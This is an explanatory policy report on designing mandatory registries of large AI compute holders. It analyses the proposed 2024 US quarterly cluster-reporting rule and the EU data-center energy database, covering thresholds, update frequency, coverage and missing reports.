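# Mandatory registries of large AI compute owners: design and update frequency

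## What a registry of AI compute owners records

A registry of AI compute owners is an official record of who holds the chips used to train and run large AI models, how many chips each holder has and where they are. "Compute" means computing capacity, and a registry is mandatory if the law requires holders to report to it. No government appears to run a full registry, although several collect some of the same information for other reasons.

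An AI chip is a processor built mainly for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. The measure ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips. Both matter for training, which takes place on a cluster, a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one job.

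Training requires clusters because a few chips would take far too long. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent 246 million H100-hours training its model Grok 4. That would take a single H100 about 28,000 years and a cluster of 100,000 H100s a little over three months. If Epoch AI's figure of 310 gigawatt-hours for the whole run is right, the cluster would draw about 126 megawatts on average. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), though a popular service runs many copies. The compute used in training runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now holds some 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

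### Why governments might want to know

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the part of AI development that a government can most easily see. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, whereas chips come from very few factories, anyone with access can count them, and large numbers of them need buildings with conspicuous power and cooling.

Export control is one use for that visibility. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to a number of countries, but some chips still reach forbidden buyers. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy* predicts that a globally enforced registration rule would probably cut smuggling immediately and show the US government how much compute key organizations have, though this depends heavily on the enforcement being global.

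Another aim is to oversee training. Training a frontier model requires a large cluster, so a list of large clusters shows where such training can happen. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep much of the record, since they already track each customer's consumption for billing. Energy planners also have an interest in the registry because they must find the electricity, and a single site can now need hundreds of megawatts.

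The last purpose is still hypothetical. States that agreed to limit AI training would want proof that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking a state's declared uses of compute and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. The second task requires accounting for the use of every known data center and establishing that nobody has a hidden one. A registry helps with the known sites, but it cannot by itself rule out a site that its owner never reported.

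### Owner, operator and user

The company that legally owns a chip often neither houses nor uses it. Anthropic's expansion with Google's TPUs splits these roles among several companies. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how a company called AI XPV Platform borrows from investors, buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom (2026), the chip company that set up the platform with two investment firms, expects the racks to go into sites that use Fluidstack, a data center operator. The sites Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic include Lake Mariner, where project companies of the developer TeraWulf own the buildings.

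For a rack installed at Lake Mariner, the owner is AI XPV Platform, the operator is Fluidstack and the user is Anthropic. TeraWulf is the landlord, and the lenders have a claim on the rack if Anthropic stops paying.

A registry that records only the owner would list a financing company that trains no models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little of the hardware, so an owners' registry would have listed almost nothing under its name. If all three parties had to report, the same rack would appear three times, and someone would have to match the entries before adding anything up.

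Epoch AI uses an informal definition of ownership in its figures. It credits rented compute to the cloud company, and it may credit a technology company with chips that outside investors partly own. That is reasonable for research, but a legal duty needs a sharper definition so that each company knows whether it must file. Recording the right company names also takes care. Observer's *Why Blackstone's President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) reports that a purpose-built company will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic as part of a $63 billion financing that Blackstone and three banks announced in October 2026. Two Anthropic subsidiaries signed the leases, and the parent guaranteed the rent. A registry that recorded only the contracting parties could miss the parent company on each side of the deal.

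### The design choices

The designers of a registry must decide whether each entry describes a legal entity, a site, a cluster or a chip. Heim and colleagues concentrate on the legal entity that owns and runs data centers, which is sensible for imposing duties because a legal entity can file reports and pay fines. Inspectors need to know the site, and anyone judging who could train a large model needs to know the cluster, because 100,000 chips in one network can handle training runs that would be impossible if the same chips were split among fifty unconnected rooms. Some proposals track individual chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss a ledger of chip transfers with a physical identifier on each chip, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have manufacturers report output and sales to an international body. *OHGOOD* sketches an organization to hold the list of owners.

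The reporting threshold, the size above which a holder must report, varies widely between proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which seven TPUv7s would exceed. Baker and colleagues cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months. A low threshold catches people who split their holdings but produces many more reports. Any fixed threshold would also reach smaller organizations over time as computing power gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, and at that rate a cluster just over the threshold would cost a fifth as much after four years.

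The fields follow from the purpose. A useful entry would give at least:

- the legal owner and its parent company, the operator and the main users
- the address, and the power supply of the site
- the model and number of chips, and how they are networked
- the date that the figures describe

The information in a registry of AI compute owners is worth stealing. Sastry and colleagues, writing about compulsory reports of training compute, warn that a regulator holding all the reports would become an attractive target for commercial and state espionage, and that even one employee moving from the regulator to a competing firm could do damage. A government can publish the whole registry, keep it confidential, or publish only totals. The choice also affects accuracy, because outsiders can correct only the entries they can see.

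Updates can be scheduled, say every quarter, or event-driven, with a report due within a set number of days of a sale or a new cluster. The lenders to AI XPV Platform expect to release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks arrive. An annual report would show that build-up at one or two points, while a rule requiring notice of each stage would produce about 16 reports. Event-driven reporting could also cover changes in which no hardware moves. For example, Broadcom could take over the lease if Anthropic defaulted. The weakness of event-driven reporting is that an owner who sends nothing may have bought nothing or may have ignored the rule, and only a scheduled report of "no change" settles which. Some designs add a report on purchases or construction planned for the coming months.

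### Measuring completeness, cost and timeliness

A registry's completeness, or coverage, is the share of what should be on it that is on it. This share depends on whether one counts owners, sites or capacity. Suppose a country has 100 owners who together hold one million H100-equivalents. Four hold 200,000 each, sixteen hold 10,000 each, and the other eighty hold 500 each.

| Owners on the registry | Coverage by owners | Coverage by capacity |
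|---|---|---|
| The 4 largest | 4% | 80% |
| The 20 largest | 20% | 96% |
| All except the 4 largest | 96% | 20% |

The registry in the top row records most of the compute even though it omits nearly all owners. The one in the bottom row lists almost every owner but misses four-fifths of the capacity, which could happen if the largest owners won an exemption on grounds of security or trade secrecy. Compute in the invented country is concentrated among a few owners, as it is in the real world. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held about 71% of global AI compute in late 2025.

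Changes in legal ownership can change coverage even if no chips physically move. If the threshold is 100,000 chips, only the four largest owners must report. If one of them then transfers its chips to twenty new companies with 10,000 each, coverage by capacity drops from 80% to 60%. Applying the threshold to the whole corporate group would prevent this, provided that the registry can tell which companies belong to the group, but a financing company with outside owners may not belong to any group.

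All these percentages are shares of a true total that the registry cannot supply. Somebody has to estimate that total from another source, such as chip makers' sales. But sales figures include chips that are not yet running in clusters. Epoch AI notes that vendors may book revenue when a server assembler takes delivery, and that installation can take further weeks or months.

The work a registry requires is easiest to measure in hours. The reporting hours are the number of reporters times reports per year times hours per report, and the agency spends additional hours checking entries and chasing missing ones. If a report takes 20 hours, quarterly reports from all 100 owners take 8,000 hours a year. The 20 largest owners account for 1,600 of those hours, and the other 80, which hold only 4% of capacity, account for 6,400.

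Timeliness has two parts. The update interval is the time between one scheduled report and the next, and the reporting lag is the time between the date a report describes and the date the registry shows it. With an interval of *T* months and a lag of *L* months, the newest figures on view are *L* months old on the day they appear and *L + T* months old just before their replacement arrives. If a fleet grows smoothly by a factor *g* each year, figures that are *a* months old show a share of the true fleet equal to

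*g*^(−*a*/12).

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025. For a fleet growing at that pace, an annual registry with a three-month lag would show 71% of the true capacity just after each update and 18% just before the next, even if every owner reported accurately. Quarterly reports with a one-month lag would keep the figure between 89% and 63%.

### What a census and a sample can each do

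A census collects data from every owner, so it can show both the total and what each owner holds. A sample survey collects data from some owners and estimates the rest. It is cheaper and often faster, but it can't show what any particular owner outside the sample holds.

When a few owners hold most of the compute, as in the invented population, a simple random sample gives the right total on average, but any single estimate is nearly useless. Suppose someone estimates the total by drawing 20 of the 100 owners at random and multiplying their combined holdings by five. There is a 40% chance that the sample includes none of the four giants, which gives an estimate of about 200,000 instead of a million. With one giant in the sample, the estimate is about 1.2 million, and with two it is about 2.2 million.

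The survey should cover all the large owners and only a sample of the small ones. Surveying the 20 largest counts 960,000 H100-equivalents directly, and sampling ten of the 80 small owners gives an estimate of the other 40,000. This requires asking 30 owners instead of 100. Even if the estimate for the small owners were wrong by half, the national total would be off by only 2%.

A census and a sample survey both start from a frame, the list of known owners or sites. An owner missing from the frame receives no census form and cannot be drawn for a sample, so neither method finds owners who are hiding.

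### Which purposes need names

A sample is enough for any use that needs only a total. Heim and colleagues mention several such uses for compute records, including following national trends, seeing how compute is distributed and measuring its environmental effects. Most energy planning also needs only totals, but the utility that serves Lake Mariner has to know about that site in particular, because it alone is due to have 378 megawatts of computing load. In a small district, the total may cover only one company's data center.

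Enforcing export controls requires knowing who holds the chips. Auditing a random sample of buyers could show roughly what fraction of chips had been diverted, but it would not identify who holds the chips outside the sample. Overseeing training also requires names, most importantly the user's, which a registry of owners may not include.

A treaty that capped each country's total compute would still need a list of sites, because the other parties would have no reason to believe a total they couldn't trace to places an inspector could visit. Under a rule like the 16-chip proposal, a single unlisted cluster could itself be a violation, and an estimate of the national stock would not reveal it, even if the estimate were accurate to 2%. Inspectors could save effort by visiting a random sample of sites, but the list they sampled from would have to be complete first.

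## The US plan for quarterly reports on large computing clusters

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report to the government every quarter on any very large computing cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire. The department never adopted it, but the rule is the closest the United States has come to a registry of large clusters. Its text is detailed enough to work out much of what the government would have learned and what it would have missed.

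### From the executive order to its revocation

The rule came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from two groups. The first was companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose AI models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The second was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, who would have to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

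The order provisionally covered clusters of machines that were in a single data center, connected by links of over 100 gigabits per second, and theoretically able to perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Commerce was to replace this threshold with its own definition and update it regularly.

The power to demand the reports came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, used that power to send out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. The survey went to companies the bureau had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use models. The bureau's press release of that September, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*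 (2024), calls it a pilot survey. It was a limited test of a cluster registry because the bureau selected recipients based on model development, not cluster ownership. A company that owned a large cluster and only rented it out may never have received the survey.

The bureau released the proposed rule on September 9, 2024 and took comments until October 11. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Three days later he signed a second order, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the first and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The bureau never finalized the reporting rule. It is unclear whether the bureau formally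 withdrew the proposal, but cluster owners don't have to comply with a proposed rule either way.

The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order the same reports again as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no general federal duty to report a computing cluster inside the United States. The closest equivalent is part of an export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but shipments to companies headquartered in the US need only a report. Law firms describe the reporting duty differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU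 Remote Access* (2026) places the duty on the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips. Under either description, the reports concern chips in those five countries and would not cover clusters in the United States.

### How the quarterly reports would have worked

The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) applied to US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the country, and entities organized under US law, including their foreign branches. It did not clearly cover subsidiaries incorporated abroad. Anyone covered had to email the bureau if they had carried out an "applicable activity" or planned to within six months. The applicable activities were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

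Notices were due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. They could be brief, since the bureau would reply with detailed questions. The company then had 30 days to answer the questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to any request for clarification.

The rule was partly forward-looking. A notice due on April 15 had to include everything planned up to October 15. Because notices were due every three months and covered plans for the next six, a cluster planned well in advance would have appeared in two notices before the company acquired it. This is an advantage over a registry that records only completed purchases.

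The advantage disappears when a company acts quickly. Suppose it decides on April 16 to buy a cluster. Its first notice is due on July 15, by which time it may already have the chips. If the bureau sends its questions that same day, the answers are due on August 14, and one round of corrections and one of clarifications could last until September 4. That is 141 days after the decision, without allowing the bureau any time to read what it receives, and such a delay matters when companies build as fast as xAI built Colossus. Plans are also weaker evidence than purchases, because companies cancel and postpone orders. The bureau would have had to keep planned clusters separate from existing ones to avoid counting capacity that was never built.

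The rule required companies with nothing new to report to send an affirmation of "no applicable activities" in each of the seven quarters after a notice. A company whose last notice was due in April 2025 would have sent its seventh affirmation in January 2027 and could then have stopped. During those 21 months, the bureau would have known from a missing email that something was wrong. It could not have inferred anything from the silence of a company that had never filed, because such a company did not have to send affirmations.

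The rule was less clear about clusters that stayed in use. The executive order covered anyone who "possessed" a cluster, but the rule's list of applicable activities consists of events: acquiring, developing, coming into possession. Read literally, the list would let a company finish its affirmations and stop reporting while still running the same machines. The bureau's explanation of the rule, however, has companies reporting for as long as they meet the requirements. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed letting owners confirm that a cluster was still operating instead of describing it again. For a registry, that would be better than either reading, because it takes the owner very little effort and gives each entry a recent date. The list also left out sales, so the bureau would have had to learn of a sale from the buyer's notice, if the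 rule covered the buyer.

The rule also did not settle who "possesses" a cluster when several companies have roles in it. At Lake Mariner, the duty to report could have fallen on AI XPV Platform or on Fluidstack. Anthropic's duty to report would have been clear only if it trained a model above the threshold for training runs.

The questions the bureau committed to asking were all about models, covering training plans, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behavior. The list omitted location and total computing power, the two facts the order required about every cluster, though the bureau could have added them and presumably would have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting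 Requirements RFC* (2024) for questions on each cluster's location, use, security and emergency procedures.

Refusing to report carried a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). The fine is trivial for a company with tens of thousands of AI chips, though the threat of prison might have worried its executives more.

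### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on the chip and the number format. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers, so reaching 10^20 takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers or 50,500 with 8-bit numbers. It takes fewer than half as many of Google's newer TPUv7 chips.

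| Chip | Chips needed at 16-bit precision | Chips needed at 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| Google TPUv7 | 44,000 | 22,000 |

The rule specified part of how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, and owners had to leave out sparsity, a method of skipping zeros that doubles the speed Nvidia advertises. But the rule did not specify the numerical precision. A cluster of exactly 100,000 H100s, a size that companies were building in 2024, would have fallen 1% short of the threshold at 16 bits and reached almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. Developers train models in both formats, so the owner could have defended either figure.

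CCIA and another trade association, SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, both asked for consistent ways of measuring compute. They recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But those principles cover the compute used to train a model and would not have settled how to rate a cluster's peak speed.

The 2026 export rule avoids this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 TPP with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because halving the length doubles the speed. The license requirement for remote access starts above 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A registry could use the same unit.

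### How the threshold ages

As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more owners even if none spends more. Suppose that each owner in the invented country of the previous section keeps its chips in one cluster and that the threshold is 50,500 H100s. At first only the four giants, with 200,000 each, report. At the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimates, the same money buys about five times as much computing after a little over four years. If every owner rebuilds its cluster then, the sixteen middle owners go from 10,000 to just over the threshold, and the number of reporters rises from 4 to 20. The eighty smallest owners would take nearly twelve years to reach the threshold.

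Ageing of this kind has some benefit. In the example, it raises the share of computing capacity covered from 80% to 96%. But five times as many companies have to report, and the added companies hold only 16% of the capacity.

The bureau expected the number of covered companies to grow and noted that updating the thresholds might limit the increase. Raising the threshold would have kept the list short, and there is a case for doing so when the largest known site, Colossus 2, has about 30 times the compute at which the rule required reporting. But a cluster of 60,000 H100s remains as capable as it was when someone builds a bigger one, and it can produce better models as training methods improve. MIRI cited algorithmic progress and improvements made after training among the reasons why thresholds might need adjusting, and these are reasons to lower a threshold, or at least not to raise it.

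Whether the government should raise or lower the reporting threshold depends on what the reports are for. To follow the handful of companies at the frontier, it should raise the threshold as the frontier moves. If it wants to know who could train a model with a particular dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold over time, because the compute needed for that ability falls.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected to all compute thresholds in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024). It argued that the duty to report should depend on a model's performance, because some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless while others trained with less are dangerous. This objection is reasonable for the training-run threshold but much weaker for the cluster threshold, because a cluster has no test scores. The government would be asking about clusters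 to learn what someone could train on them.

### Splitting a cluster to avoid reporting

The rule applied its threshold to each cluster separately and did not add up an owner's clusters. An owner could have held 200,000 H100s without reporting any of them by splitting them into four separate clusters of 50,000, each 1% below the threshold at 8-bit precision. If all four giants in the invented country split their chips into clusters below the threshold, the share of capacity covered would drop from 80% to zero.

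Machines belonged to the same cluster if fast links connected them "transitively", which means that if A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, then A and C are in the same cluster. The executive order had also required the machines to be in a single data center. The proposed rule dropped that condition, so an owner could no longer avoid reporting by moving half the machines to the building next door. But it also raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so an owner could avoid reporting by joining two halves with slower links, or by using slower links throughout, and accepting some loss of efficiency in training.

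A company that splits its chips into clusters below the reporting threshold would train a very large model more slowly, but it could still finish within a month. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, just under the threshold, would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training that requires a notice. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, it would need 29 days.

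The threshold for training runs would have applied in many of these cases, since the company doing the training had to file even if the cluster was exempt. It would not have applied to owners who used their chips only to run finished models. Foreign customers renting a US cluster also generally fell outside the definition of a covered person. A neighboring clause of the executive order directed Commerce to propose a separate rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs.

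The 2026 export rule is harder to evade by splitting up compute. Its threshold of 12 million TPP can be met by one data center or by several "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also adds up the compute provided to each customer and takes into account the customer's ultimate parent company. A domestic registry with a group-wide threshold would also remove the gain from splitting, and could still list each cluster separately.

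### The dispute over quarterly reports

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. Eight months after sending a mandatory survey, it would not say publicly that even one company did. It put the total work for new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies reported, each would spend 333 hours a year, or about 83 hours a quarter, far more than a single response to a US energy survey requires.

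The plan's brief justification for quarterly reports was that they would give the government timely information, and that fixed dates would reduce companies' work by helping them plan.

The trade associations thought quarterly reports were too frequent. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only annual reports. All three thought the estimate of 333 hours was too low. The Chamber said the work would involve the staff who manage computing infrastructure, build models and test them, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for compute, and the lawyers who support all of them. CCIA added that the bureau would struggle to review so much material every quarter.

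None of the three offered its own figure for the hours. Even if the true figure was five times the bureau's estimate, each company would have spent about 1,670 hours a year, less than one full-time employee works. That is a small expense for the owner of a cluster with 50,000 H100s. SIIA's worry about start-ups is hard to reconcile with thresholds that only companies with very large computing budgets could reach, though it would become more reasonable as the thresholds aged.

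The complaint about complexity is more convincing, but it applies mainly to the questions about models. Compiling red-team results and security practices takes specialists, whereas an owner already knows where its cluster is and how many chips it contains. The bureau could have addressed much of the complaint, and kept its record of clusters just as current, by asking for those facts every quarter and leaving most of the safety questions to an annual report.

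Less frequent reports would also have made the rule less effective at giving advance notice of planned clusters. If companies reported every six months on their plans for the next six months, a planned cluster would appear in only one report before its acquisition. With annual reports that still looked only six months ahead, a company could decide on a purchase and complete it in the second half of the year without any advance notice. To prevent this, annual reports would have to cover a full year of plans, which are presumably less reliable than plans for six months.

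MIRI suggested sending the bureau extra reports between quarters for significant unexpected developments, and tying the reporting schedule to the typical length of large training runs. Grok 4's training run took a little over three months on 100,000 H100s, and a run of that length would appear in about one quarterly report.

*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, supported quarterly reports and called for companies to disclose unforeseen abilities of their models within a week. It also proposed an actual registry of large collections of chips. Data centers would report the type and number of their chips, update the figures routinely and give prompt notice of significant purchases, while chip makers would separately report large sales. The chip makers' reports would have improved the rule most. The bureau's plan relied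 on companies to decide whether they met the threshold and report themselves if they did, and sales records would have given the bureau a way to find companies that had decided they didn't. But the proposed registry kept the order's original threshold, including the requirement of a single data center, so on its own it would have become outdated and encouraged companies to split their chips between sites, just as the rule did.

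Confidentiality caused less disagreement. The Defense Production Act already forbids publishing the information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense. The trade associations wanted an explicit assurance that nobody could obtain it through a freedom of information request. They also wanted better security than email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email gives little protection if an intruder can read the whole inbox. It suggested a secure portal like one the federal cybersecurity agency runs for software companies.

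Under such terms, the public could not have checked the entries. MIRI proposed several levels of confidentiality, so that officials could share some information more widely than the rest. That seems workable for clusters, because the location of a site that draws a hundred megawatts is hard to keep secret, whereas a competitor could profit from knowing what the site's owner plans to buy in the next six months.

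## The EU database of data centers and its missing entries

Since 2024, the European Union has required every data center above a fixed size to report to a central database each year. The scheme was designed for energy policy, so it records electricity and water use but not the number of AI chips. In the first round, only about a third of the data centers thought to exist took part.

### Who reports, and when

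The duty comes from the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The rules cover any data center whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power rating of at least 500 kW. That is enough to run roughly 400 H100s at about 1.26 kW per chip, the power use of Grok 4's training run. The threshold in the US plan was more than a hundred times higher.

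The company that operates a data center files a separate report for each location. Each report lists the site's owner and operator, its municipality and the month it opened, along with figures for installed power, floor area, energy, water, reused heat, and server and storage capacity. The form has no field for the number or model of chips, or for who owns them. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

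A member state can set up its own reporting platform, which passes the data on to the European database. In other states, operators enter the data directly. The first deadline was September 15, 2024, and later reports are due each May 15. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so a site that opens in January 2026 first has to report in May 2027.

If a site's installed power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. A site that grows from 10 MW to 110 MW on October 1 would report about 35 MW, though it never had that much installed on any day of the year. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) wants every operator to report the power installed on December 31 instead, which would be better for a registry. The current rules also let operators report either the power of the installed equipment or the maximum load the building can support, so DIGITALEUROPE wants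 them all to report the maximum load, as Germany already requires. A single definition would make figures comparable across countries, but this one would not distinguish a half-empty building from a full one.

Processing the reports adds further delay. The first analysis of the 2023 figures, the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), came out in July 2025, 18 months after the end of that year. This delay matters only moderately for the EU as a whole. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) gives a forecast that EU data center capacity will rise from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW in 2030, or about 18% a year. At that rate, figures 18 months old show 78% of the true total. They would show an eighth of the true total for a fleet that quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in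 2025.

### The first round

The consultants who analyzed the data for the Commission found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers (35%) had reported. The rate varied greatly between countries.

| Country | Estimated data centers | Reporting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
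| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The count was zero for Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Estonia had sent figures for three sites, but the consultants left them out because they were ranges rather than exact numbers.

Governments caused some of this nonresponse. Dietrich's *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (2025), written for the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory and certification company, found that 21 countries had not passed the necessary national laws by the end of January 2025. Three had not appointed the representative who gives operators access to the database, so operators there could not report. The Commission's consultants also mention late submissions and technical problems with bulk uploads.

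Enforcement was weak too. The Green Web Foundation wrote in *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for failing to report. Dietrich did find penalties in the national laws of Germany and the Netherlands. Germany had the highest response rate of any country, which suggests that penalties help, but the Dutch rate was lower than the French one.

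The consultants describe the result as a sample of about one in three sites that still offers valuable insights, but the sample was not random. German sites make up 44% of the respondents but only 21% of the estimated total. Giving German sites less weight could correct for that, but weighting cannot supply data for countries with no respondents or show how the operators who refused differ from those who complied. A better remedy would be to draw a random sample of the missing sites and follow up with each operator until it responds. This would resemble the US energy surveys that combine a monthly sample with an annual census.

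### Why the true response rate is unknown

The 35% figure does not measure compliance, because neither number behind it is limited to sites that had to report. Only 608 of the 770 data centers were above 500 kW (597 in the same document's breakdown by size). The rest were smaller or did not state their power. Some of the smaller ones were German, because Germany's own law applies from 300 kW.

The total of 2,199 comes mainly from Data Center Map, a voluntary online directory, with additions from national associations and other sources. Nobody knows how many of those sites exceed 500 kW. The response rate among sites required to report was 28% if all of them do, and 55% if half do. Large sites that aren't listed in any directory would lower the rate.

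Directories also give different counts. The Commission's consultants cite a second directory, Cloudscene, which counts 529 German data centers. Using that figure would cut Germany's rate from 73% to 63%. The lists also keep growing, and Eunews (2026) reports that Data Center Map had almost 2,800 EU sites by August 2026.

The second round, in 2025, had the same problem. It is unclear how many sites reported across the EU, but the Netherlands publishes its reports. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) counted 104 Dutch data centers in them, 24 more than in the first round. That is 36% of the Dutch sites on Cloudscene, 54% of those on Data Center Map, and 57% of the Dutch Data Center Association's estimate.

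### Estimating the total from two lists

Two incomplete lists can give a better estimate of the total than either can alone, provided that someone matches their entries. Ecologists use the method to count fish, and statisticians use it to check population censuses. If the first list has *A* entries, the second has *B*, and *M* entries appear on both, the estimated population is

*A* × *B* / *M*.

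Suppose that in a hypothetical country, 120 data centers have reported to the registry and a directory lists 150. Matching by address shows that 90 sites are on both lists, so the registry contains 60% of the directory's sites. If sites in the directory are no more or less likely to report than other sites, the registry also contains about 60% of all the sites in the country. Since it has 120, the total is about 200. The two lists together name 180 different sites, so about 20 are on neither.

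The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the lists are independent. Suppose the country has 40 more data centers whose operators avoid both lists. None of the three numbers changes, so the estimate stays at 200 although the true total is 240, and the registry appears to cover 60% of sites when it covers 50%.

This kind of error is likely in Europe. Operators submit most of Data Center Map's entries themselves, and a company that refuses to tell a regulator about a site probably won't list it there either. Records of large grid connections would make a better second list, because few big data centers can run without a grid connection.

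Missed matches have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. The same building may appear under its landlord's name on one list and its tenant's on the other. If the analyst in the invented country missed ten of the 90 matches, the estimate would rise from 200 to 225. Both lists also have to cover the same kind of site at the same date. A registry with a 500 kW threshold and a directory with no threshold do not meet this requirement.

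For the Netherlands, the sizes of the two lists are public, but the number of sites on both lists is not. If all 104 reporting sites were on Data Center Map's list of 194, the estimate would be 194. If only 80 were, it would be about 252.

### Missing sites and missing capacity

Data centers vary so much in size that even an exact count of the missing sites would give little indication of the missing capacity. In the first round, the average installed IT power per data center was 17.1 MW, but the median was 1.3 MW. The 1,429 missing data centers would hold 1.8 GW if they were all of median size. If they matched the average, the total would be 24 GW, twice the capacity that InfoCom gives for the whole EU in 2025.

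The average of 17.1 MW is itself almost certainly wrong. It would give the 770 sites about 13 GW in total, which is also more than the whole EU supposedly had two years later. That comparison is not decisive, because estimates of the EU total vary widely. Eunews gives over 50 GW based on Data Center Map, which may include planned sites. But the reported energy use also suggests that the average is too high. The average site's IT equipment used 15.5 million kWh in the year, equivalent to a constant draw of 1.8 MW, or only 10% of the average installed power. The same calculation gives 48% for the median figures and 41% for the German averages. At a similar load, the average EU site would have about 4 MW installed.

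The breakdown by size makes 17.1 MW look even less plausible. Only 55 sites reported more than 10 MW. Even if every other site were at the top of its size band, those 55 would need to average 167 MW each to produce the reported mean.

Average installed power is 13 times the median, whereas average energy use is about three times the median. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* attributes the high averages to large data centers, but large sites should raise average energy use along with average installed power. A mistake in units would explain why the two ratios differ. If the operator of a single 9 or 10 MW site had entered watts instead of kilowatts, that alone could have raised average installed power from 4 MW to 17 MW.

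The consultants list misread units among the possible causes of their outliers. They also found 183 sites with implausible full-load hours (annual energy use divided by installed power), many below 50. Reporting an installed power a thousand times too high would turn 4,000 hours into four. One of the consultants' basic checks would have missed such an error, because it flagged a site only if its installed power in kilowatts exceeded its annual energy use in kilowatt-hours.

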